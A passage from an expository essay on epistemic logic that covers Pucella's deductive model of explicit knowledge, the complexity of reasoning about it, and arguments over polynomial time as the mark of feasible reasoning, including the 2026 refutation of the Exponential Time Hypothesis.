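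The eavesdropper's observations and rules meet these conditions if recv(x) is true only when she has received x. For example, if an intercepted message contains encr(x, y), it also contains x, so the decryption rule never leads to a false conclusion about what she has. The converse fails in state s1, where K has(m) holds but X has(m) does not.

### Reading the laws of X off the rules

An axiomatisation is a list of axioms and inference rules from which one can prove formulas. It is sound for a class of structures if every provable formula is true in all their states, and complete if every formula true in all their states is provable. Pucella starts with propositional logic and the usual axioms for K. They make K closed under implication and ensure that whatever the agent implicitly knows is true. An agent also implicitly knows whether it implicitly knows φ. Three more axioms cover explicit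 knowledge and observation:

- X1: Xφ ⇒ KXφ
- X2: Ob(p) ⇒ XOb(p)
- X3: Ob(p) ⇒ KOb(p)

X1 and X3 hold because states the agent cannot tell apart have the same observations, and so the same derivations. X2 holds because any term is derivable from itself. X1 and the axioms for K also imply that if an agent does not explicitly know φ, it implicitly knows that it does not. Suppose Xφ is false. Then KXφ is false too, since whatever is implicitly known is true. The agent implicitly knows that KXφ is false, by the axioms for K. It also implicitly knows X1, that Xφ implies KXφ, so it implicitly knows that Xφ is false. In s1, for example, the eavesdropper implicitly knows that she does not explicitly know has(m).

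These axioms are sound and complete for the class of all structures, whatever the agent's rules. They therefore contain everything that holds of X in general, which is very little. For an agent with known rules, Pucella adds one axiom per rule. The rule t1, ..., tn ▷ t becomes

(Xt1 ∧ ... ∧ Xtn) ⇒ Xt

with the terms translated back into formulas. The decryption rule, for instance, becomes

(X has(inv(y)) ∧ X has(encr(x, y))) ⇒ X has(x)

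One can then copy a derivation into the logic line by line. In s2, the eavesdropper observes recv(inv(k2)). She then explicitly knows that she observes it (by X2), that recv(inv(k2)) holds (by the axiom for the observation rule), and that has(inv(k2)) holds (by the axiom for the Receive rule). The remaining steps to X has(m) are similar.

The axiom for a rule that infers y from x and "if x then y" is

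(Xφ ∧ X(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Xψ

This closure law makes K so demanding. It holds of K for every agent, but it holds of X for every φ and ψ only if the agent can make the inference using its rules, which the eavesdropper cannot.

The new axioms are sound but not complete for structures with the system D. For example, none of the eavesdropper's rules has a conclusion that begins with "not", so she cannot derive not(has(m)) from any observations. The formula ¬X¬has(m), meaning that she does not explicitly know that she lacks m, is therefore true in every state of every structure with her rules. The axioms do not prove this formula, because they express what her rules let her infer but not that she has no other rules. They would all still be true if she had an extra rule that let her infer not(has(m)) from nothing, but the formula would then be false.

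Pucella therefore proves completeness for a wider class of structures, those whose deductive system contains at least the rules of D. He also shows that the axioms suffice for D itself for formulas in which every outermost X lies under an even number of negations. The "if" part of a conditional counts as negated. "If she has intercepted these three messages, she explicitly knows has(m)" is such a formula, so the axioms prove it.

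Security analysts, however, usually want to prove that an adversary cannot compute something. To do so, they have to either reason about the derivations, as in the earlier argument that the eavesdropper's rules soon stop producing anything new, or use an algorithm that decides what her rules can derive.

### Several agents, and one agent simulating another

With n agents, a state has the form (e, O1, ..., On), and each agent has its own observations, deductive system and operators. Alice's implicit knowledge that Eve, the eavesdropper, cannot compute the secret m becomes

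K_Alice ¬X_Eve has(m)

This is true if Eve cannot derive has(m) in any state that Alice cannot tell apart from the actual one, even if Alice has never thought about Eve's rules.

To let Alice reason explicitly about Eve, Pucella gives Alice rules that mention what Eve observes and knows. For each rule that lets Eve infer t from t1, ..., tn, Alice has a rule that lets her infer "Eve explicitly knows t" from "Eve explicitly knows t1", ..., "Eve explicitly knows tn". Pucella calls this simulative inference. Another rule lets Alice infer from "Eve observes p" that Eve explicitly knows she observes p. If Alice explicitly knows that Eve has intercepted the three messages in s2, Alice can work through Eve's derivation and conclude that Eve explicitly knows has(m).

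Kaplan and Schubert's observer similarly queries a copy of Mary's belief machine, but that machine answers "no" as well as "yes", whereas Alice's copied rules produce only positive conclusions. If Eve has intercepted only the two messages of s1, Alice will derive neither that Eve explicitly knows has(m) nor that Eve doesn't. The king's third adviser, who suspects that the second lacks certain rules, would need further rules to conclude anything about what the second cannot infer.

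### How hard it is to reason about the agent

A formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of some structure. To check whether a guarantee follows from a specification, an analyst can test whether the specification and the negation of the guarantee are satisfiable together. If they aren't, the guarantee follows. Pucella measures the difficulty of deciding satisfiability as a function of the formula's length.

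For one agent with any deductive system, satisfiability is NP-complete, as it is in propositional logic. The algorithm treats each part of the form Xψ as an atom, keeps track of the conditions in X1 to X3, and looks for a model in the logic of K alone. In 1977, Richard Ladner proved that a satisfiable formula of that logic has a model with no more states than the formula has symbols, so a short proof of satisfiability exists. Once there is a model, one can write rules that give the agent only the explicit knowledge the formula requires.

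The problem is different if the deductive system is fixed, because one can't then choose rules to suit the formula. It is always NP-hard, since the formula may be any formula of propositional logic. For some systems it can be arbitrarily hard, because deciding what a system derives can be arbitrarily hard.

Pucella states that satisfiability remains NP-complete if a nondeterministic algorithm, which may guess a short proof and check it, can decide derivability in polynomial time, and if the number of observations in each state is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. The proof also assumes a polynomial limit on the observations' total length. The algorithm for satisfiability guesses a small structure and, for each state and each Xψ, whether ψ is derivable, then checks these guesses.

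The first condition seems too weak, because a system in NP guarantees short proofs only of derivability, and the algorithm must also check guesses that ψ is not derivable. For example, a system could have, for each satisfiable set of clauses, a rule that infers a term encoding the set from no premises. Derivability in this system is in NP, because a model of the clauses serves as a short proof. But if p is the term for some set of clauses, ¬Xp is satisfiable exactly when the clauses are not. If the theorem covered this system, unsatisfiable sets of clauses would have short proofs too, and NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. The theorem's proof does work if an algorithm can decide derivability in polynomial time, since it can then check both kinds of guess.

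With two or more agents and arbitrary systems, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The logic of K alone is already this hard for several agents, who may know things about one another's knowledge, so adding X does not raise the complexity.

If several agents have fixed systems that are each decidable in polynomial time, Pucella shows only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 raised to a polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE lies within EXPTIME, but nobody knows whether they are equal.

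| Agents | Deductive systems | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| One | any | NP-complete |
| One | fixed and decidable in polynomial time, with polynomially many observations of limited length | NP-complete |
| Two or more | any | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | fixed and decidable in polynomial time | PSPACE-hard and in EXPTIME |

All of these results concern the difficulty of the analyst's reasoning, not the agent's. The eavesdropper has to decide whether her rules derive has(m) from the messages she has intercepted, which takes polynomial time because her rules belong to a class that Pucella calls local. An analyst who reasons about her in this logic still faces an NP-hard problem, because the formula may contain a hard propositional problem unrelated to her. Satisfiability for one agent with any system is NP-complete, even though for some systems no algorithm can decide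 what the agent can derive. As Halpern and colleagues point out, finding out what an agent knows is a separate task from deciding which formulas are valid, that is, true in every state of every structure.

An analyst often has an easier task than deciding satisfiability. If she has written out all the states of a finite structure, as in the example of s1 and s2, she only needs to check whether a formula is true in a given state. She can go through its subformulas from shortest to longest and mark each state according to whether the subformula is true there. This takes polynomial time if derivability can be decided in polynomial time.

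### Lists, awareness and impossible worlds

The most direct way to avoid omniscience without giving the agent an algorithm is to list, for each world, the statements the agent knows there. The awareness approach still requires the agent to know a statement implicitly, but also requires the statement to be on a list of those the agent is aware of. The impossible-worlds approach keeps Hintikka's definition of knowledge but lets the agent consider worlds that break the laws of logic. For each impossible world, the modeller lists the statements that are true there, and the list may include both φ and "not φ" or neither.

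In comparing these approaches, Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that they credit to Heinrich Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues. For any finite set F of statements, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the statements in F. The modeller can also choose any consistent set of facts about the actual world.

For the proof, suppose F contains only "the gate is open" and "the gate is not open". The first approach simply lists these two statements. In the second, an algorithm returns "Yes" for these two and for nothing else. With impossible worlds, the agent considers a single world possible, in which just these two statements are true. In the awareness model, the agent considers no world possible, so every statement is true in all the worlds it considers possible, but it is aware only of the two statements.

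The approaches stop being equivalent if the agent must consider at least one logically possible world. In awareness and impossible-worlds models, everything the agent knows must then be true in that world, so it can no longer know both that the gate is open and that it is not. With impossible worlds, an agent that knows that it knows p must then also know p, whereas in an awareness model it may be unaware of p. Lists and algorithms are unaffected because what the agent knows in those approaches does not depend on the worlds it considers. Awareness and impossible worlds obey the same laws again if everything the agent knows must also be true.

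Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ more once probability is added. Suppose Alice does not know whether a large number n is prime, and puts the probability at one third. If n is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so an awareness model gives probability 1 to its being prime, whatever Alice is aware of. With impossible worlds, she can give positive probability to worlds in which n is composite. But then almost none of the laws of probability hold. Each probability must still lie between 0 and 1, though the probabilities of φ and "not φ" may add up to more or less than 1.

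One objection is that deduction rules add nothing, since a list can represent any set of statements an agent could derive. Pucella concedes that the original algorithmic model can represent everything his model can. The theorem, however, shows only that a suitable list exists. To write the lists for s1 and s2, a modeller must already know that has(m) belongs only on the second, which is what the analysis was supposed to determine. With rules, she specifies the eavesdropper's abilities once and works out the answer for any set of intercepted messages. Unlike lists, the rules also provide laws for X. This seems a good answer to the objection, although the laws do not cover what the agent cannot derive.

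Rules are less useful when nobody knows them, as when Alice wants to reason about whether Eve has decrypted a message but does not know, or care, what method Eve uses. For this case, Halpern and Pucella suggest an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message in some worlds and not in others, and each group of worlds has a probability. They recommend impossible worlds for cases like that of the large number n, where Alice considers it possible that n is prime and also possible that it is not. The difficulty is specifying which impossible worlds to include.

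The proposal describes the worlds indirectly and discards only those that fail a simple test. If Alice cares about k different numbers, the description allows 2ᵏ combinations of prime and composite, only one of which is arithmetically possible. As she works out more answers, she discards more combinations. This comes close to an algorithmic account, because what Alice knows depends on the test she has run.

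### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work studies hyperintensional attitudes, which can differ between logically equivalent statements. Explicit knowledge in Pucella's sense can be hyperintensional because the rules work on the form of a term. Other proposals derive this property from what the agent has in mind or understands, not from what it can infer.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* illustrates its objection to the awareness definition with a geometry exam in which a student must say whether an angle is 30 degrees. She has learned every theorem she needs but does not think of the one about exterior angles, so she is unaware of a step in the proof. Under the original definition, she still has explicit knowledge of the answer, because the question makes her aware of it.

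The proposed remedy adds that she cannot distinguish worlds that differ only in statements she is unaware of. She therefore cannot distinguish the actual world from one in which the missing step is false. In that world, her information does not rule out a further world in which the angle is not 30 degrees. To know the answer explicitly, she must be aware of it, and it must be true in every world she can reach through such a chain. The answer is not true in all of these worlds, so she correctly counts as not knowing it explicitly.

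Explicit knowledge in this logic is still closed under implication. If an agent explicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ", then she is aware of everything in ψ, and ψ is true in all the worlds reached by the chain, so she explicitly knows ψ. A chess player who has every relevant statement in mind would still know whether White can force a win. The paper deliberately leaves out cases in which the search is too large for the player.

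Something similar is true of the logic that Kubyshkina and Petrolo developed for the example of William III and nuclear war. In that logic, an agent is ignorant whether φ is true if the agent's information leaves the question open or if the agent does not grasp φ's topic. The topic of a complex statement combines the topics of its atoms, regardless of connectives such as "not" and "and". An agent who grasps those topics is therefore never ignorant whether a tautology built from the atoms is true, however long it is. The logic fits William, who lacks the concept of nuclear war, but not an agent who has all the concepts and too little time to reason with them.

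*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for limited resources such as time, memory and energy by attaching costs to pieces of evidence and introducing operators for what an agent can know within a given budget. These are the costs of obtaining evidence, so in Pucella's terms they affect which observations get into O, not how hard it is to derive something from O. The two ideas could be combined, since Pucella takes each state's set of observations as given.

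*Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) is closer to the deductive model. It explains information in terms of inference rules, and its agents can have different rules. In one example, agents with a fixed ability to draw inferences solve an epistemic puzzle. As in the story of the king's advisers, justifying one agent's rules requires knowledge of the others' rules.

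## Why polynomial time is taken as the mark of feasible reasoning

Pucella's logic is easiest to use when a program can decide in polynomial time what the agent's rules derive. The same condition often serves a second purpose, which is to separate rules that describe usable knowledge from rules that describe an ideal reasoner. The argument for using it in this way has four steps:

1. Explicit knowledge is what an agent can produce when asked.
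2. The time and memory an agent can spend on a question grow at most polynomially with the size of the question.
3. So derivability in the agent's deductive system must be decidable in polynomial time.
4. Conversely, any deductive system decidable in polynomial time describes knowledge that an agent could feasibly have.

The size of a question, n, is the combined length of the agent's observations and the query. Steps 1 and 2 directly require only that the agent reach a "yes" in polynomial time whenever the fact is derivable. But if a known polynomial p(n) limits how long any "yes" can take, an agent that has found no derivation by time p(n) can stop and answer "no", so it has a decision procedure. Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three and needs its own support.

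### The Cobham–Edmonds thesis

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis identifies feasible computation with polynomial time. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed a version of it in 1965. Edmonds had found a method for pairing as many points of a network as possible along its connections. Trying every pairing would have taken far too long, and he wanted to express his method's advantage without referring to a particular computer. His criterion was that the running time grew no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

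*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the usual reasons for drawing the line at polynomial time. The exact number of steps in a computation depends on details such as how many memory tapes the machine has and how the input is encoded, but changing these details almost never moves a problem across the line. For example, a machine with one tape may need about t² steps to imitate t steps of a machine with several. A computation of n³ steps could then take about n⁶, which is much longer but still polynomial.

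Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can factor numbers in polynomial time and nobody knows how to do so on an ordinary computer. Aaronson considers it a merit of the distinction that it reflects such a large change in the machine. What the eavesdropper can feasibly know from the product of two primes therefore depends on her hardware as well as her rules.

Polynomial time is also closed under composition. If one procedure turns an input of length n into an output of length n³, and a second takes quadratic time, running the second on the output takes about n⁶ steps. An analyst can therefore combine feasible procedures without checking again that the whole is feasible. Neither the class of procedures that take at most n² steps nor the class that take at most n^(log n) steps is closed in this way.

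This second advantage has a drawback. Anyone who accepts that quadratic time is feasible and that feasible procedures can be chained must also accept n⁴, then n⁸, and eventually n¹⁰²⁴ for a chain of ten procedures that each lengthen their input as much as quadratic time allows. No agent could carry out n¹⁰²⁴ steps even for n = 2. Feasibility in practice is not closed under composition, and the thesis replaces it with a tidier notion that is closed.

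The remaining support is empirical. Polynomial-time algorithms turned out to be efficient in practice, and exponential-time ones inefficient, so often that complexity theorists became comfortable equating polynomial time with feasibility. Aaronson treats why this works so well as an open question.

### Knowing as having an efficient method

Step 1 raises a difficulty because an agent's answer can depend on how the question is asked. Most people can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but far fewer can name the prime factors of 8,051, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson takes a similar example from Stalnaker, who used it to ask whether someone who can only confirm the product knows the factors.

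The deductive model has the same problem. If the eavesdropper has rules for multiplication, then for the right primes p and q she can quickly derive that p × q equals the published product. By the definition, she explicitly knows this fact, even though she has no idea which primes they are. Deciding whether a given fact is derivable is a different task from finding the fact. Pucella's eavesdropper avoids this problem because her rules start from messages she has received rather than from every number she could write down, but a modeller who adds arithmetic has to be more careful.

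Aaronson proposes treating much of knowledge as having a method. To ask "Do you know Spanish?" or "Do you know the rules of bridge?" is to ask whether a person has an internal algorithm that answers a large family of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, the eavesdropper knows how to check products but not how to factor, and whether she "really" knows the factors is not a further puzzle. The proposal also explains cases that are misdescribed if knowledge is treated as a list of stored facts. A person may need time to recall that 91 is composite, even if they have met that fact before, but will agree at once that 83,190 is composite, which they have probably never met.

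Complexity theory also requires families of questions, because a single question, such as whether White can force a win at chess, has no growth rate. To apply the polynomial standard to chess, theorists have to consider boards of every size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. This result supports the intuition about the chess player but does not strictly apply to her, since she plays on a board of only one size.

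A theory of "knowing how to compute efficiently" can include principles for combining abilities without bringing back omniscience. One such principle is that anyone who knows how to compute f and g also knows how to compute f + g. Closing an agent's abilities under such principles could conceivably let it compute everything, but Cobham had already shown that it need not. He defined the efficiently computable functions, without mentioning machines or running times, as the smallest set that contains some basic functions and is closed under certain ways of building new ones. In Aaronson's version, the basic functions include addition, multiplication and reading off a binary digit, and new functions are built by pairing, composition and bounded recursion.

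Most of the power of Cobham's definition comes from bounded recursion. If f is efficiently computable and never makes its input longer, then the function that takes x and k and applies f to x about |k| times is also efficiently computable, where |k| is the number of binary digits of k. To allow enough repetitions, Cobham included a function that turns x into 2 to the power |x|². The result has about |x|² digits, so using it as k permits about |x|² repetitions, and applying the function twice permits about |x|⁴. The restriction on length is essential because squaring a number, for example, roughly doubles its number of digits, so squaring a hundred times would multiply the length by about 2¹⁰⁰.

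The resulting functions are exactly those computable in polynomial time. Abilities can therefore be closed under reasonable principles without growing into the ability to compute everything, which answers the worry. This does not answer the objection about n¹⁰²⁴, because the closure also contains functions that take that long. The definition is also harder to use than it looks. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow notes how much work it takes to fit even a digit-by-digit comparison of two numbers into Cobham's scheme.

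### Measuring proofs instead of time

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a different test in *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006), comparing the length of a claim to knowledge with the length of a proof of what is known. By this test, a system's agents avoid logical omniscience if every valid assertion of the form "F is known" comes with a proof of F whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the assertion.

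Hintikka's logic fails the test unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists expect. If F is a tautology, KF is valid and only one symbol longer than F, but if NP and coNP differ, some tautologies have no proof of polynomial length. A short formula can therefore assert knowledge of a fact that takes a very long proof to establish. Justification logics pass the test. They replace KF with "t is a justification for F", where the term t records the evidence for F. A fact that takes a long argument needs a long t, so the claim to know it is also long. Artemov and Kuznets later strengthened the test to require that a procedure find the proof in polynomial time, since a short proof is no use to an agent who can't find it.

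Rules can pass the polynomial-time test but fail the proof-length test. Suppose an agent observes a counter with 100 binary digits, all set to 0. The agent's only rule is that if the counter can reach a reading, it can reach the next one. The shortest derivation of "the counter can reach 100 ones" has about 10³⁰ steps. But a program can immediately decide whether a given reading is derivable, because every 100-digit reading is derivable.

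Which verdict is right depends on how the agent answers queries. An agent that has to go through its derivations one step at a time will never get to 100 ones, but one that has noticed the shortcut can answer immediately. Step 4 of the argument should therefore require that the agent have the fast procedure, not merely that one exist. Primality testing, for example, was always in P, but that didn't help anyone test a number until 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first polynomial-time test proved to work on every number.

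### How much an agent can spend

The polynomial limit in step 2 is looser than the limit that finiteness alone would impose. A real agent has a fixed speed, a fixed memory and perhaps a minute to answer, and none of these grows with the length of the question. A polynomial limit also covers an agent that buys faster computers or recruits helpers as its questions get longer, provided that these resources don't grow exponentially. With 300 propositional atoms, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ truth assignments to check. Even with one processor for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, each processor would have about twenty billion assignments to check.

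The polynomial-time limit matters in practice because designers often build systems under it. Halpern and Pucella give the example of distributed computing, where designers want a polynomial-time protocol, but computing the knowledge needed to act optimally may take longer unless P = NP. A specification that requires a processor to act as soon as it implicitly knows something can then be impossible for any such protocol to meet.

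Polynomial time is probably still too generous a limit to describe what people can do. Aaronson sees no reason to think that humans can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Factoring is in NP, so anyone who could solve them efficiently could also factor enormous numbers, which people plainly cannot do. It isn't even clear that an unaided person can solve everything in P. A person can test a number for primality with pencil and paper, but if paper is allowed, it is hard to say why a computer is not.

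Assuming that an agent's resources grow polynomially is generous, which supports step 3 but weakens step 4. If a task is too hard even for such an agent, it is certainly too hard in the long run for an agent with fewer resources. But a task that such an agent can manage may be far too hard for a real one.

### Hard in the worst case, easy on most days

A problem is outside polynomial time if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs. An agent may never meet those inputs. If it doesn't, Step 3 excludes a set of rules that the agent uses successfully every day, and implies that the agent lacks knowledge it can produce.

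Propositional satisfiability is the standard example. SAT solvers handle many large industrial problems using conflict-driven clause learning. The solver tries values for atoms, and when they lead to a contradiction, it adds a clause that excludes the combination responsible. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow observes that even if P ≠ NP, such programs may work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

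Solvers do fail on some inputs that look simple. A person sees immediately that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. But when the problem was written as clauses, the solvers of Aaronson's day tried one arrangement after another, and theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on such formulas. So whether an input is hard depends on the method, and an agent with different rules may find it trivial.

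Step 3 also has a gap for small inputs. Zoe can fill in the eight rows of her table for three atoms, and a computer can fill in the billion rows for 30 atoms in about a second, even though the method takes exponential time.

The best defence of step 3 is that it concerns guarantees. The claim that an agent explicitly knows whatever its rules derive is false if even one case is too slow. Worst-case analysis is the wrong tool for predicting whether the agent will usually answer, or for showing that an adversary will fail. Security depends on typical cases being hard, because a cipher that was hard to break for only a few keys would protect almost nobody.

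Cognitive scientists have had a similar debate. Iris van Rooij, in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), discusses the claim that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions that minds can compute with realistic resources. If so, psychologists can reject a theory of, say, how people choose explanations if no mind could compute what it requires. Many researchers had made the claim precise by equating "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time". Van Rooij argues that this definition is too strict and could lead them to reject true theories.

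The proposed replacement is fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the input size, c is a constant, and f depends only on k but may grow arbitrarily fast. Large inputs are then manageable as long as k stays small. Suppose Zoe's theory has 1,000 atoms, but fixing the truth values of a particular ten turns every clause into a simple "if–then" rule. She can try all 1,024 assignments to those ten atoms and apply the rules each time, which takes a small fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needed for the full truth table. With 50 such atoms, there would be about 10¹⁵ assignments, and the method would no longer be practical.

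This repairs step 3 for agents whose problems have the right structure, and it replaces the vague appeal to "ordinary cases" with a testable condition, that k is small when people reason well. But it does not help with step 4. Every polynomial-time problem is also fixed-parameter tractable, so the new class contains all the impractical problems in the old one and adds others, since f(k) can be enormous even for k = 5.

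### Polynomial but out of reach

The table shows how long a computer that carries out a billion steps per second would need for four running times.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.01 microseconds | 0.03 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 27 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| n²⁰ | 3,200 years | 1.1 × 10¹³ years | 3.2 × 10²³ years | 3.2 × 10⁴³ years |
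| 2ⁿ | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 4 × 10¹³ years | 3.4 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

An algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. It is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps for every n from 2 to 143, and once n is large enough for 2ⁿ to exceed n²⁰, both algorithms would take many times the age of the universe to run. In Aaronson's more extreme example, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one is faster until n reaches about 31 trillion.

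The polynomial standard does track how much an agent gains from better equipment. Faster hardware multiplies the input size that a polynomial algorithm can handle in a given time, but only adds to the size that an exponential one can handle. In a day, the computer in the table can handle inputs of size 44,000 if the algorithm takes n³ steps and 46 if it takes 2ⁿ. A computer a thousand times faster can handle sizes of 442,000 and 56. The gain is still small when the polynomial has a high degree, since with n²⁰ steps the size rises only from 4 to 7.

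Running times like n²⁰ arise easily in deductive systems, because a rule with many variables has a great many instances. Fortnow illustrates the difficulty of P versus NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. This task can be written as a single rule with 44,850 premises, one for each pair among 300 people, and the conclusion that such a group exists. Since 300 is fixed, trying all the groups takes polynomial time, with an exponent of roughly 300. The conclusion therefore counts as feasible knowledge under step 4 for anyone who has the list of friendships, even though a billion users would give more than 10²⁰⁸⁵ groups to try.

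Large constant factors can also make a polynomial-time algorithm infeasible. An algorithm that takes 10³⁰ · n steps runs in linear time, which is normally the best one can hope for, but at a billion steps per second it would need about 30 trillion years even for n = 1.

So step 4 is false as it stands. A weaker version, which is defensible, says that a system is a good candidate for feasible knowledge if derivability can be decided in time bounded by a low power of n, with a modest constant, and the agent has the procedure for deciding it. But this version depends on machine details, and the original was attractive because it did not. An n² bound on one kind of machine may be n⁴ on another, so the analyst has to specify the machine.

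### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps for n atoms, but there are faster methods. Cook mentions a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with at most three atoms or negated atoms in each clause. Later algorithms reduced the base further. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time.

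The hypothesis was convenient for writers on knowledge because it implied that an agent reasoning completely in propositional logic would need exponential time on some inputs, a much stronger conclusion than P ≠ NP provides. They can no longer use this argument, because the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm of the company's refutation on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own result ten days later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data and explains that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results.

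Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, restate OpenAI's main theorem. For clauses with at most k atoms or negated atoms, where k is fixed, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n atoms in time

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the exponent improves to O(n / √log n). Anthropic's algorithm achieves the same two rates. In both cases the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any ε it is eventually below εn, and that contradicts the hypothesis.

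A theory entails a statement exactly when no assignment makes the theory true and the statement false, so the result for satisfiability also applies to entailment. Brunner and colleagues note that one can rewrite clauses of any length as short ones while lengthening the formula by at most a constant factor. Deciding satisfiability for a formula of length L, with no restriction on its clauses, therefore takes at most 2^(O(L / √log L)) steps.

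Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extend the saving. They prove that if a machine that may guess can confirm a "yes" in t steps when it guesses well, an ordinary machine can answer the same question without guessing in 2^(O(t / √log t)) steps. Before this, researchers didn't know whether the exponent could be smaller than every constant multiple of t. However, Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithms don't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

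### A theorem with no usable inputs

None of this gives an agent any new answers. The function √log n grows so slowly that, even with a hidden constant of 1 and few clauses per atom, the bound cuts the exponent to a tenth of n only when n reaches about 10⁴³. OpenAI's paper does not state its constants, so Dias and Lima first calculate the consequences of different values. If the constant in the general bound were 2, the bound would improve on trying every assignment only once there were about 10³² atoms. The threshold would be about 10¹²⁶ atoms if the constant were 3, and about 10³⁵¹⁷ if it were 10.

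The version of OpenAI's algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound is an exhaustive search on every input smaller than Szeider's threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables.

An algorithm that avoids exhaustive search is not necessarily faster than it. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per atom, the running time it guarantees stays above 2ⁿ until the total number of atoms and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The comparison is even less favourable against good algorithms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's method with the best known ones. After several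 improvements, it estimates that the method is faster on general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

Majdoddin argues that better engineering would not close most of the gap, because it comes from the structure of the method. No algorithm that is in the same class as Anthropic's and uses the same reduction can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants. That calculation counts only the largest term in the running time. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class, but its constants are far too large. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

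Satisfiability thus gives two examples of growth rates failing to predict feasibility. SAT solvers answered large practical queries while most theorists believed that the problem took exponential time. When that belief turned out to be false, the solvers' users gained nothing. Someone who inferred in September 2026 that complete propositional reasoning was infeasible because it took exponential time would have had a false premise, but would not have been wrong about any agent.

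In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because n / √log n eventually exceeds n^0.99, or n raised to any other fixed power below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that rested on the old hypothesis also hold under this weaker one, with slightly smaller exponents. One can still argue that complete inference takes nearly exponential time, but only by assuming another unproved conjecture.

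### P versus NP and the limits of the standard

P versus NP remained open in early December 2026. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks researchers have no good approach to that. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so being confident that no proof will come in a lifetime now amounts to being confident that centuries of research would not produce one. The reply has some force because AI systems overturned a hypothesis that autumn that much of the field had built on, but it concerns only when the question will be settled.

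The polynomial standard is problematic whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, a program can decide propositional entailment in polynomial time. By step 4, an agent that knew every propositional consequence of its information would then count as having feasible knowledge, even though the algorithm might be too slow ever to use, and the old problem of omniscience would return. If P ≠ NP, step 3 excludes complete propositional reasoning, even for an agent whose solver has never failed to answer a query.

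In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel considered a stricter standard than polynomial time. He described a machine that determines whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, and wrote that the consequences would be "of the greatest magnitude" if it needed only about Kn or Kn² steps, for some constant K. Later theorists replaced the n² with an arbitrary power of n and so arrived at P versus NP. That change was sensible for a general theory of computation, but an agent with a deadline needs something closer to Gödel's version. Some deductive systems meet his standard, including Horn rules without variables, for which a program can derive everything that follows in time proportional to the total length of the rules and observations.

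## Horn theories and how inference from them runs

A Horn clause is a clause with at most one unnegated atom, and a Horn theory is a set of Horn clauses. The name comes from the logician Alfred Horn, who pointed out their significance in 1951. There are three kinds:

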